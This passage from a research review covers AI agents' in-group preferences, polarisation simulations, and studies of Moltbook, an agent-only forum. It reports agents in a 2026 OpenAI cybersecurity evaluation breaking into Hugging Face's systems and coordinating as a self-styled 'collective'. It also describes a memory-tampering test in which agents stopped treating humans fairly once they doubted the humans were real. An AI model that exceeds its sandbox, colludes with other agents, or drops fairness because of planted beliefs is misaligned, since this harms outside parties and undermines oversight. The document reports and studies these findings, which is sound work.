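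Some models tended to pick whichever text came first, which can hide a preference based on content. Suppose a model picks the first text regardless of content in 80% of trials, and picks the AI version in 90% of the rest. If each version comes first in half the trials, the model will pick the AI version in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of trials overall, which understates its preference when it chooses by content.

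A preference for AI-written text could still be a preference for one's own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used Laurito's data to separate the two. Let *y* be how often model *j* chooses text by model *i* over the human version. Then

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ (if i = j) + error

Here μ is the overall average, *a* is how appealing the writer's text is to every model, *b* is the choosing model's general preference for AI-written text, and γ is its extra preference for its own text. For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, so γ is 0.013. Across all three kinds of text, γ was 0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of 0.05, so any extra preference for their own text was small compared with the preferences the models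 shared. All five models chose GPT-4's advertisements at least 77% of the time.

Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest, but anyone can recompute the figures from the public data. The five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Familiarity may explain the shared taste. Żatuchin cites a study in which AI judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, whoever had written it. Models trained on similar material probably find one another's prose predictable. Żatuchin's review also cites research in which strong AI judges preferred their own answers on questions with a checkable solution. Those answers were mostly right, so the preference was largely justified. When 20 judges compared answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own and nine rated their own lower.

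A researcher could distinguish loyalty from style by swapping the labels, presenting a human advertisement as AI-written and an AI one as human. If the models' choices followed the label, they would be favouring a kind of author. If the choices followed the text, the models would be responding to its style or quality, and a larger group of human judges could help to separate those two. Either way, sellers who write their own advertisements might have to pay for AI writing help just to be considered, as Laurito and colleagues point out.

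### When the other group is human

Wang and colleagues tested for bias against humans using a version of Tajfel's allocation task. Their 64 GPT-4o-mini agents played students at one school. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to give points to two other students. Option 7 treated both recipients equally, and lower-numbered options increasingly favoured the student from the agent's own group. There were three sets of options, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

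| Outsider's loss per point gained | Option 1 (insider, outsider) | Option 7 | Average choice, other group are agents | Average choice, other group are human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points | 12, −21 | 0, 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| One point | 18, 6 | 12, 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 19, −14 | −2, −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents' average choice stayed close to option 7 when both recipients belonged to the same group, but they favoured their own group when the recipients came from different groups. In the middle row, their average was close to option 4, which gives the insider 15 points and the outsider 9. Favouritism was strongest in the last row, perhaps because equal treatment there left both recipients with a loss. An agent that only wanted the largest total would also have avoided option 7. However, option 13 gives the same total as option 1 with the insider's and outsider's points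 swapped, so the lean towards option 1 still shows favouritism.

The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents favour their own group by default, a habit learned from human writing, but that a learned norm of treating people fairly suppresses it. Hu and colleagues found the preference for "we" over "they" in nearly all the models they tested that had not yet been trained as chatbots, which supports the first part of this explanation.

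In the version of the experiment without humans, the agents played students, and the instructions divided them into Groups A and B. Their favouritism towards Group A is therefore much like the response to arbitrary labels in other studies, and it does not show that agents feel solidarity with other AI systems. The agents were also told that their own results would depend on the points others gave them, so some may have expected their group to give them points in return.

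An agent usually can't see who it is talking to and has to rely on its input. If it treats people fairly only when it believes a person is present, a false belief can remove that protection. Wang and colleagues tested this by tampering with the agents' stored information so that they doubted whether the humans were real. Favouritism returned with all three sets of options. Compared with choices between two members of the same group, the average shifted by about half an option to nearly five options, depending on the method. A check that kept unverified claims about people's identity out of the stored information brought the choices back to the middle.

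In these runs, somebody deliberately created the doubt. Wang and colleagues expect ordinary uncertainty to have the same effect but did not test it separately. An agent that thinks the "human" is part of a simulation has not decided to harm a person, but a real person in that position would still lose points.

Soffer's experiment also compared how models responded to humans and to AI systems, and showed little sign of hostility to humans. The models followed wrong answers from humans 11.8% of the time and wrong answers from unlabelled participants 13.3% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. They did give extra weight to other AI systems. The unlabelled participants may be a poor point of comparison, though, because the models may have assumed these participants were human.

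That extra weight could matter when one person works with several agents. Soffer and colleagues give the example of a human reviewer who objects after several AI reviewers have approved a change. When six AI participants were wrong and a single human was right, the models followed the AI majority 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when nobody dissented. Reasoning again reduced conformity, to 6.9% when a human dissented.

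Agents have also formed a group outside such experiments. In July 2026, agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Caticha and colleagues recount that the agents had separate tasks but used shared infrastructure as a message board, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. In some messages, the agents called themselves a "collective". This is evidence of cooperation and perhaps of a group identity, but it does not show that the agents saw people as an opposing group.

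### Following one's own side

Findings on whether agents divide by opinion seem to conflict. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reported that agents moved towards extreme positions when they mostly heard views like their own. According to *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), later work, including a study by Piao and colleagues, showed that human-like polarisation can emerge when agents interact in a network. But the 2026 paper also describes a 2025 study in which debating agents moved towards agreement. Those agents had no distinct personalities, and no network limited who influenced whom. Okawa's groups of agents also quickly agreed on an investment, and that study used a model in which each agent responds to the group's average position.

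Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, let agents choose whom to follow. Each of the 500 agents had a persona, including a party affiliation, based on a respondent to a large survey of American voters. At each step, a randomly selected agent could write a post about a news story, repost or follow another agent. GPT-4o-mini made the agents' decisions, and each run lasted 10,000 steps.

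The researchers measured segregation with the E–I index. If *E* is the number of follows that cross party lines and *I* is the number within a party,

E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index is −1 if every agent follows only its own side, and would be about 0 if agents followed at random and the two parties were the same size. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92% of follows stayed within a party. A tenth of the users received 75–80% of all follows. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

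Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. However, their basic platform used a simple one, which filled half of each agent's feed with popular posts by users it did not follow. A version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test. Segregation did not fall in that version, which supports their conclusion about echo chambers. But the most popular user's number of followers dropped from about 203 to 56, so the algorithm had produced much of the inequality.

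The other changes to the platform had little effect on whom the agents followed. Showing agents more posts from the other party made almost no difference. Neither did hiding users' biographies, presumably because their posts still revealed which side they were on. Promoting posts that expressed empathy and reasoning helped most, but it moved the index only to −0.74.

A simpler explanation is that the agents were acting out the roles they were assigned. The researchers had told them which party they supported, and GPT-4o-mini was probably trained on a lot of text about how American partisans behave online. The segregated network emerged during the run, but the agents were divided by party from the start. The study also measured follows and reposts rather than changes of opinion, so it shows that agents sorted themselves into like-minded circles, but not that those circles made them more extreme.

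### How a slight lean becomes a camp

On Larooij and Törnberg's platform, reposts spread messages and introduced agents to new users. Agents then followed some of those users, whose posts gave them more to repost. If agents also change their minds in response to what they read, their choice of whom to follow and the influence of those they follow can reinforce each other.

An agent that leans slightly towards building a tram line might approve of 55% of the posts in favour and 45% of the posts against, on a platform with equal numbers of both. Its lean then becomes the share of accepted arguments that are in favour.

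- If it follows the authors it approves of and accepts everything they write, 55% of what it accepts is in favour, so its lean stays the same.
- If it reads an even mix and accepts only the posts it approves of, the figure is again 55%.
- If it does both, it favours its own side once when choosing authors and again when judging their posts.

With *p* as the agent's current lean, the third case gives a new lean of

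p′ = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

An agent that starts with a lean of 55% reaches 60% after one round, 69% after two, 83% after three and 99.8% after five. An agent that starts at 45% moves just as fast in the opposite direction, so two agents that began almost in agreement end up in opposing camps. If half of the feed is an even mix of posts by strangers, exposure to other views slows this change, but the first agent still reaches 81% after five rounds.

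### The conditions for two camps

In the simulations by Caticha and colleagues, agents split even though they cannot choose who they hear from. Each agent answers yes-or-no questions, each represented by a list of 30 numbers, *x*. An agent's opinions are a list of 30 weights, *w*. The agent answers yes if the weighted sum w · x is positive and no if it is negative. Two agents can therefore agree on some questions and disagree on others.

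At each step, the software picks a question, a speaker and a listener at random. Suppose the listener thinks that the speaker's answer has a probability *a* of being right, and that the speaker has a probability *d* of reporting the opposite of the truth. The listener then expects to hear that answer with probability

Z = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

If *a* is 30% and *d* is 20%, *Z* is 38%, so the answer mildly surprises the listener because a speaker it trusts has disagreed with it. If *d* is 80%, *Z* rises to 62% because the listener expects to disagree with a speaker it distrusts.

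After each message, the listener adjusts both its opinion and its trust in the speaker to make the message less surprising. It makes the larger change to whichever it was less sure of, so a listener with a firm opinion mostly lowers its trust in the speaker. The listener's opinion moves towards the speaker's if it trusts the speaker, and away if it distrusts them.

These rules are enough to divide a population without any labels. In eight simulations of 400 agents, opinions and trust started out random, and each agent heard every other about 500 times. The agents split into two camps that trusted their own members and distrusted the other side. Membership depended on chance differences at the start. Trust works here like following on a social network, because it determines whose messages change an agent's mind.

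The researchers then added the arbitrary labels and the biased agents, with these results:

| Bias | Result |
|---|---|
| Very weak, or in very few agents | Two camps unrelated to the labels |
| Moderate and widespread, for one's own label | Camps match the labels in both trust and opinion |
| Strong but less widespread, for one's own label | Trust follows the labels, but opinions do not |
| Widespread, for the other label | No consistent camps |

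In the second row, every agent had a bias of 0.5, and the match between labels and opinions was 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. In the third row, the bias was twice as strong but each agent had only a 50% chance of having it. The match was only 0.03, and it stayed there even when the simulation ran 2,000 times longer. The unbiased agents maintained a disagreement unrelated to the labels, which gave the biased agents conflicting signals. Testing agents one at a time could therefore show how biased each one is without showing how the population will divide.

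No camps form in the last row because the relationships contradict one another. If two agents labelled A both trust an agent labelled B, they will both move towards its opinions and so towards each other's, but their bias makes them distrust each other.

When the agents discussed 100 questions instead of five, they formed camps that matched the labels in both trust and opinion under a much wider range of conditions.

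A different bias may help explain why some groups of language models converge instead. When simulated agents overestimated their agreement with everyone, regardless of label, trust spread and the whole population reached a consensus, but when they underestimated it, distrust became widespread. Training tends to make chatbots agreeable, as Park and colleagues suspected it had with the agents in Smallville, so agents with no strong reason to disagree may behave more like the simulated agents that overestimated their agreement.

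Caticha and colleagues also tested whether a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would update its opinions and trust as the equations predict. To test its opinions, they asked it questions about invented places, such as which of two canal locks had opened first. The prompt listed six conflicting records and introduced an analyst who had been right on a stated number of the last 20 questions. The researchers measured how many further records it took to reverse the model's answer, with and without the analyst's view. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and the predictions held nearly as well in a separate test of trust.

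The link between the two tests is the weak point. In the opinion test, distrust came from a poor record, and it is sensible to believe the opposite of what an analyst reports if that analyst has been wrong on all 20 questions with two possible answers. In the trust test, distrust came from disagreement, but the researchers measured only how the model's trust changed. Language models would split into hostile camps as the simulated agents did only if they moved their opinions away from someone just because they had disagreed before. Combining the tests would show whether this happens in a single exchange. The model could first read several opinions it disagrees with from one speaker, then hear that speaker's view on a new question. The researchers could then check whether the model's own answer moved the other way.

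## What happened on Moltbook, and who was speaking?

Moltbook is a public forum, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents write the posts and people are only supposed to read them. Its agents have many different owners, personalities and purposes, so researchers can observe how agents interact outside an experimenter's control. But they often can't tell whether an agent or a person wrote a post, whereas in the games and simulated towns they knew that agents had written the messages.

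### How the site works

An owner installs OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on the owner's computer, and describes the agent's personality in a text file. The owner then adds a "skill" file from Moltbook, registers the agent, and confirms ownership by email and a post on X.

According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a scheduler called the heartbeat then wakes the agent at regular intervals. The agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting on a post or writing one. It does nothing more on the site until the next heartbeat. *Form Without Function* gives the interval as 30 minutes, while *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), which covers only the first two weeks, gives at least four hours.

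Posts belong to topic forums called submolts, like Reddit's subreddits. Agents can comment on posts, reply to comments, upvote or downvote either, and follow one another. Votes add to an agent's public score, called "karma".

The checklist strongly affects what agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files and found six changes in the first 40 days. Posts per day halved after the site redesigned the checklist at the start of March. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until the site made it a step in the checklist. A single edited file may therefore be the cause when thousands of agents change their behaviour at once.

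### From launch to decline

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 and said that AI had written all of its code. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted 44 posts that day and about 7,400 two days later, when the site became widely known. By then, its users had created more than 4,500 submolts, but only 486 of them contained a post.

On 31 January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz told Schlicht's team that the site's database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that outsiders could read 1.5 million access keys, 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages. They could also post as any agent and rewrite existing posts. The team closed the last of these holes early the next morning.

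In February, Moltbook added a test meant to keep humans out, and news of its purchase by Meta followed in March. It is still running in December 2026 as part of Meta's AI division, but with far less activity. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers the site until 6 October. By then, the number of agents active each week had fallen by more than 90% from its peak, and only a few tens of new agents a day were starting to post or comment. The remaining agents still produced about 10,000 posts a day.

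Published figures for the site's population differ enormously because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Registered accounts | Early February |
| About 17,000 | Human owners listed in the exposed database | 31 January |
| About 124,000 | Agents that posted or commented in the busiest week | Launch period |
| 184,909 | Agents that posted or commented at least once | 27 January to 6 October |

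Most registered accounts never wrote anything. Anyone could register thousands of accounts with a short script, so the average of 88 accounts per owner doesn't show how many a typical owner had, which may have been only one. Dividing the 184,909 active agents by the 17,000 owners would also be wrong, because the owner count comes from the site's first days and the agent count covers eight months.

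### Can timing reveal a human author?

Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", a remark that Fortune (2026) repeated. But the database showed who owned the accounts, not how each post was written, and readers could not tell from the posts themselves. A person could send a post directly to the site without using AI, or could tell an agent what to write about. An agent could also choose its own subject on a scheduled visit, guided only by its personality file and the site's checklist.

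Li tried to separate these cases by timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will do so at odd moments. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. If the gaps between its posts are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still four hours, but the CoV is about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Another 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

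The method probably misses many autonomous agents, because an agent does not have to post every time it wakes. If it posts at each check with probability *p*, independently of the other checks, its expected CoV over a long run is

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its checks would score 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth of them would score 0.95. Only agents that post at more than three-quarters of their checks would fall below 0.5.

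Interruptions can push the score above 1. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may post off schedule because another agent mentions it, its connection fails or its owner closes the laptop. For example, an agent that posted every four hours for two weeks, except during one 44-hour outage, would score about 1.02 unless the researcher excluded that gap.

Automated accounts can also look irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of their study and found that 99 had irregular timing, although many typically acted more than once a minute. These accounts worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. One had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures are not fully comparable with Li's, because Li measured only the gaps between posts.

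Li's main check on the method was an outage in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li infers that human-run accounts returned first. But Li also reports a high share of accounts with regular timing (47.9%) over the first few days and attributes it to scheduled agents returning before human operators, which contradicts the first explanation. The dates are also doubtful, because Li says the site was offline throughout 2 February, yet Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected 7,899 posts from that day.

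Very regular posting is good evidence of automation, but automation doesn't show that an agent chose what to say. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes around the clock. A person could not keep that up by hand, but a script could have been sending text that a person wrote. Li likewise found no significant link between an account's timing and signs of promotion in its posts. The 54.8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of accounts that people were directing.

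Timing is more useful for detecting coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial collection, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, which is plausible, although their comments were more varied than those of other accounts.

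### The invented religion and other famous episodes

On 29 January, a post announced that "The Church of Molt" was open and that 63 seats for prophets remained. Its religion, Crustafarianism, used the moulting of crabs and lobsters as a symbol. News reports presented it, along with claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, as something agents had come up with themselves. Li traced each of six such themes to the earliest message containing the relevant words and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage.

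| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in the theme's share after the outage | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-driven |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-driven |
| Promoting cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-driven |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human-driven |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
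| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

The explanation for "my human" is the most convincing. Moltbook's skill file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", so thousands of agents had read "your human" before they posted. Holtz found "my human" in roughly 9% of messages from the first few days.

The case for human authorship of the religion is weaker. It depends partly on the first author's irregular timing, which an autonomous agent could also produce. Li adds that the absurd humour and exact numbers suggest a human writer, but language models can easily write a mock religion with 63 prophets if their instructions encourage playfulness.

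The decline in the themes after the outage does not settle whether humans drove them either. Li reasons that they declined because they had depended on human effort, but they may have gone out of fashion, as jokes do. The share of "my human" fell further than the shares of three of the four themes that Li classes as human-driven, even though Li attributes that phrase to the site's instructions. The mix of content also changed, as promotional posts rose from 20% to 28% of the total and casual social posts fell by more than half.

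Messages about the religion were also a small part of the site, making up 0.51% of Li's collection before the outage and 0.18% afterwards. Some of the other sensational material did not come from agents. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several widely shared screenshots either were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

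Crustafarianism might have been an owner's joke, an agent's response to a playful personality file, or both. Price and colleagues note that no one can tell from public records whether a human prompted an agent or the agent made its own choice. The best evidence would be the first agent's private record, including its personality file, its owner's messages and what it had read before it posted. Even if an owner did suggest the religion, other agents may have taken it up without being told to.

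### How attention is divided

De Marzo and colleagues collected 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments from Moltbook. They first set aside 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. These were 0.8% of the posts but had about half of the comments, so much of the discussion on Moltbook was probably spam.

The number of comments per post is heavy-tailed, which means that most posts get few or no comments while a handful get thousands. Researchers often describe such a pattern with a power law. If *x* is the number of comments, the frequency of posts of that size falls roughly as

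frequency ∝ x^(−α)

For the larger discussions on Moltbook, the power-law exponent α was 2.22, compared with about 1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit. These exponents imply that posts with at least 1,000 comments are about 17 times as rare as posts with at least 100 on Moltbook, but only five to eight times as rare on Reddit. The power law is only an approximation, since the lognormal, another heavy-tailed curve, fitted the full eight months better.

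Voting on Moltbook differs more clearly from voting on Reddit, where upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook, the average number of upvotes grew as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so ten times as many comments brought only about six times as many upvotes.

De Marzo's team tested four explanations and rejected them all:

- **Downvotes.** Larger discussions might attract more disapproval, but downvotes made up only 0.31% of all votes.
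- **The author's standing.** Agents with more karma and followers received more votes, but allowing for this hardly changed the effect of a discussion's size.
- **Timing.** Votes might stop arriving before comments do. In fact, 99% of a post's upvotes and 98% of its comments over three days arrived in the first day.
- **Arguments.** Disagreement might attract replies but no votes. However, votes grew even more slowly in discussions where agreement outweighed disagreement.

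Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the gap between commenting and voting to the checklist, which told agents to consider commenting but at first contained no step for voting. The missing step could explain why votes were scarce but not why they grew more slowly than comments, because if agents were equally reluctant to vote on every post, every post's total would fall by the same proportion. Votes may have grown more slowly because agents comment repeatedly in large discussions but can upvote a post only once, a possibility that De Marzo's four tests do not cover.

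Discussions also grow wider without growing much deeper. A discussion's depth is its longest chain of replies, and its width is the largest number of comments at any one level. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the median depth was 3. When the number of comments increased tenfold, depth typically rose by only about a quarter, while width grew roughly in proportion to the number of comments. Holtz cites earlier research that found Reddit discussions commonly reach depths of 10 or more when a conversation develops. De Marzo's team measured depth and width only in discussions with fewer than 100 comments, which include nearly all posts but only about 38% of comments.

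### Who replies to whom?

People in a conversation answer each other, and network researchers measure this with reciprocity, the share of links that go both ways. If Agent A has commented on B's posts and B has commented on A's, both links are reciprocal. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,151,825 links on Moltbook, and 3.3% were reciprocal. They and Holtz cite figures of 22% to 70% for human networks, though some of those count follows or friendships instead of comments.

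Estimates of reciprocity on Moltbook range from about 1% to 20%, partly because the studies define a link differently. Holtz counted replies to comments as well as to posts during the first three and a half days and found a reciprocity of 19.7%. Price and colleagues counted only direct comments on posts over 12 days and found 1.0%. Their definition doesn't treat an exchange as reciprocal when A comments on B's post and B answers underneath, so their figure understates how often agents reply to one another. But such answers were uncommon. Zerhoudi's team found that 91.4% of authors whose posts received comments never commented in the discussion themselves.

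Few agents stayed long enough to form a relationship. Price's team found that 46% of accounts posted or commented exactly once. In Zerhoudi's 40-day study, 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped by the last two days. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because an agent that posted once a week could count as having stopped.

Attention appears to be extremely concentrated, but early vote counts are unreliable. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one member has everything). Price and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received, with 1% of accounts receiving 97% of the upvotes. However, one post in their data had 886,840 upvotes, nearly five times the number of agents that posted or commented in De Marzo's eight months of data. The highest total in Zerhoudi's later collection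 was 7,858. Silent accounts, a script or a fault on the site must have produced most of the early votes, so the 0.992 is weak evidence of what agents liked.

A few busy accounts also kept the network connected. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) built a network of 39,878 agents from their comments and then simulated removing some of the agents.

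| Agents removed | Share of the original network still connected |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 78% |
| The 20% whose posts drew comments from the most agents | 49% |
| The 20% that commented on the most agents' posts | 15% |

Removing 20% of accounts at random left almost all of the rest connected, but removing the accounts that commented most widely broke the network apart. Sodano and colleagues see this as a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The busiest account had written 120,969 comments, though, so some of the links probably came from spam. Losing those links would break up the measured network without ending many conversations.

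### Why human-like statistics do not show human-like relations

Several of Moltbook's statistics resemble those of human networks. For example, Holtz found that agents were on average 2.91 steps apart, slightly closer than Facebook users in the early 2010s. But short paths show only that the network has well-connected accounts. A single account that commented on everyone's posts would put all the other agents within two steps of each other, even if none of them had ever replied to another.

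Heavy tails do not require social preferences either. Suppose that 30% of new messages are posts, which is about the actual share on Moltbook once the flooded posts are removed. Each of the other messages picks an earlier message at random and joins the same discussion. A discussion that is twice as long is then twice as likely to receive the next comment. In the long run, this rule produces a power law with

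α = 1 + 1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 2.4

De Marzo's team measured 2.22. The rough calculation is not theirs, and the similarity does not prove that agents choose discussions this way. But the calculation shows that random choices, made without reading the discussions, can create a few giant discussions and many tiny ones.

AI agents elsewhere produced similar patterns without any lasting relationships. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied thousands of agents that used a small public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The number of agents that met on each page was still heavy-tailed, and a simple model in which agents copied what they saw reproduced this pattern.

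Two networks can follow the same statistical law for different reasons. On both Reddit and Moltbook, wider discussions tend to be shallower for their size, and the relationship has almost the same mathematical form. In one standard model of branching conversations, this happens because depth and width both grow with the square root of the number of comments. De Marzo and colleagues found that on Moltbook it happens because depth hardly grows with the number of comments.

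Low reciprocity and shallow discussions are better evidence about relationships because they measure whether agents answer one another, but they may reflect the site more than the agents. In Alisch's simulated worlds, 50 agents could message one another privately, and some formed lasting pairs. Moltbook's checklist instead sends each agent to a feed of new posts, mostly by strangers. In Li's data, 86% of first contacts between two agents were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and fewer than 1% came from one agent mentioning another by name. The same agents might have much deeper conversations if the checklist began with "answer the agents who replied to you".

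## Do agents on Moltbook change one another?

Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks seem to contradict each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li and colleagues) found no robust socialisation, because agents kept writing much as before, regardless of the votes and comments they exchanged. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents responded strongly to votes and converged on the norms of their communities.

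The findings of Li's and Feng's teams conflict less than they appear to. Only Li's team compared the effect of votes with chance. The norms in *MoltNet* are mostly shared formats, which an agent can follow from its first post without changing. Later studies with more data suggest that a community can change a good deal while its long-standing members hardly become more alike.

### Measuring a change in what agents write

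Both teams turned posts into text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 384 of them, that a small language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall size. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would have a similarity of 0. Distance is one minus similarity. The centre of what an agent writes about is the average of its embeddings.

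Li and colleagues first applied this to the whole site, using 290,251 posts up to 8 February. The similarity between the centres of different days was soon close to 1, although any two posts usually had little in common. The site therefore had much the same mix of subjects every day. This steady average does not show whether individual agents changed, because they can post about very different things while the overall mix stays the same.

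### Do votes and comments leave a mark?

Li's team looked for change in individual agents by comparing the centre of the earlier half of each agent's posts with the centre of the later half. They included every agent with at least ten posts. The distance was generally modest, and smallest for the busiest agents, partly because an average of 50 posts varies less than an average of five. Agents drifted in different directions, and were as likely to move away from the site's overall centre as towards it.

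The researchers then tested whether agents write more of what earns votes. They split each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of ten and found the centres of the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring posts in each block. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Next they measured how the agent's distance from each centre changed between one block and the next:

Δtop = (distance of next block from top posts) − (distance of current block from top posts)

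Δbottom = (distance of next block from bottom posts) − (distance of current block from bottom posts)

net progress = Δbottom − Δtop

Suppose an agent writes about gardening, which earns votes, and about chess, which earns none. Its current block lies 0.20 from both the gardening posts and the chess posts. Its next block lies 0.15 from the gardening posts and 0.28 from the chess posts. Δtop is −0.05, Δbottom is 0.08, and net progress is 0.13.

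That agent might have taken up gardening anyway, so Li and colleagues also shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the calculation. A shuffle is as likely to put one set of posts at the top and another at the bottom as the reverse, so shuffled values average zero. The real values would tend to be higher if votes mattered, but they also centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled ones. The result was the same when the team compared short sequences of words instead of embeddings, which makes it less likely that agents were copying a successful style while keeping their subjects.

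However, many posts had no votes for agents to learn from. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a median score of 0 over the first 100 days. If most posts in a block have the same score, the choice of top and bottom posts is partly arbitrary, and the test could miss an effect limited to agents that receive many votes.

To test whether commenting on a post influenced an agent, Li's team compared the 20 posts the agent wrote before the comment with the 20 it wrote afterwards. If commenting had an influence, the later posts should have been more similar to the post the agent commented on. The average change in similarity was close to zero, and similar to the change for a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

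The random posts controlled for shared timing, since two agents that both write about the day's news become more alike without reading each other. A whole day may be too long a window for this. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, sampled the feed repeatedly in April and May and found that its content lost much of its similarity within several hours. But a passing trend that the baseline missed would more likely create a false sign of influence than hide a real one.

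A bigger limitation is that socialisation, by definition, requires sustained interaction, but this test measures the effect of a single comment. To fill both windows, an agent also needed 40 posts within the site's first 12 days, while the average agent in *MoltNet* posted seven times in a month.

### Leaders and well-known names

Socialisation might also show up as agreement about which agents matter. Li's team ranked agents each day with PageRank, a score that gives more weight to attention from agents that also receive attention. A different handful of agents stood out each day. The study had only 11 daily networks, so it could not have detected leaders that took months to emerge.

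The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five of those had comments that named anyone or anything, and only one received valid recommendations, which did not agree with one another. The 30 unanswered posts are hard to interpret. In Li's data, 81% of posts had comments, but in the month that *MoltNet* covers, only about a third did. Some of the 30 may therefore have gone unanswered because agents didn't notice them, even if those agents could have named someone.

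### What *MoltNet* counted

Feng and colleagues combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents and about a million posts up to 28 February. They used the same embedding model as Li's team, and a second language model to label formats and emotions.

| Question | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do agents stick to their declared interests? | Similarity of posts and comments to the agent's profile | 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments passed a threshold | 5% of random pairings passed it |
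| Do communities have norms? | Groups of similar posts that follow a distinctive format | Found in 130 of 189 communities | None |
| Do votes lead to more posting? | Share of an agent's posts written after its most upvoted one | From about 60% for the most popular agents to 35% for middling ones | None |
| Do votes change content? | Similarity to the profile before and after that post | Fell for 71% of agents, from 0.345 to 0.256 on average | None |
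| Does hostility spread? | Share of comments that are hostile | 13.7% under hostile posts | 3.6% under other posts |

The first result has a proper baseline, which is how often posts matched another agent's profile. Posts matched their own author's profile hardly more often than that, although a public profile may contain little information about the private instructions an agent follows.

The posting result can arise without any response to votes. If an agent writes *n* posts and each is equally likely to be its most upvoted, the expected share that comes afterwards is

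(n − 1) / (2n)

By chance, this figure would be 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and just under 50% for one with a hundred. The 35% for middling agents is therefore about what chance would produce if they typically wrote three or four posts. The 60% for popular agents is above chance, but early posts on Moltbook had inflated vote counts, so an agent's best-scoring post would tend to come early in its record and have more posts after it.

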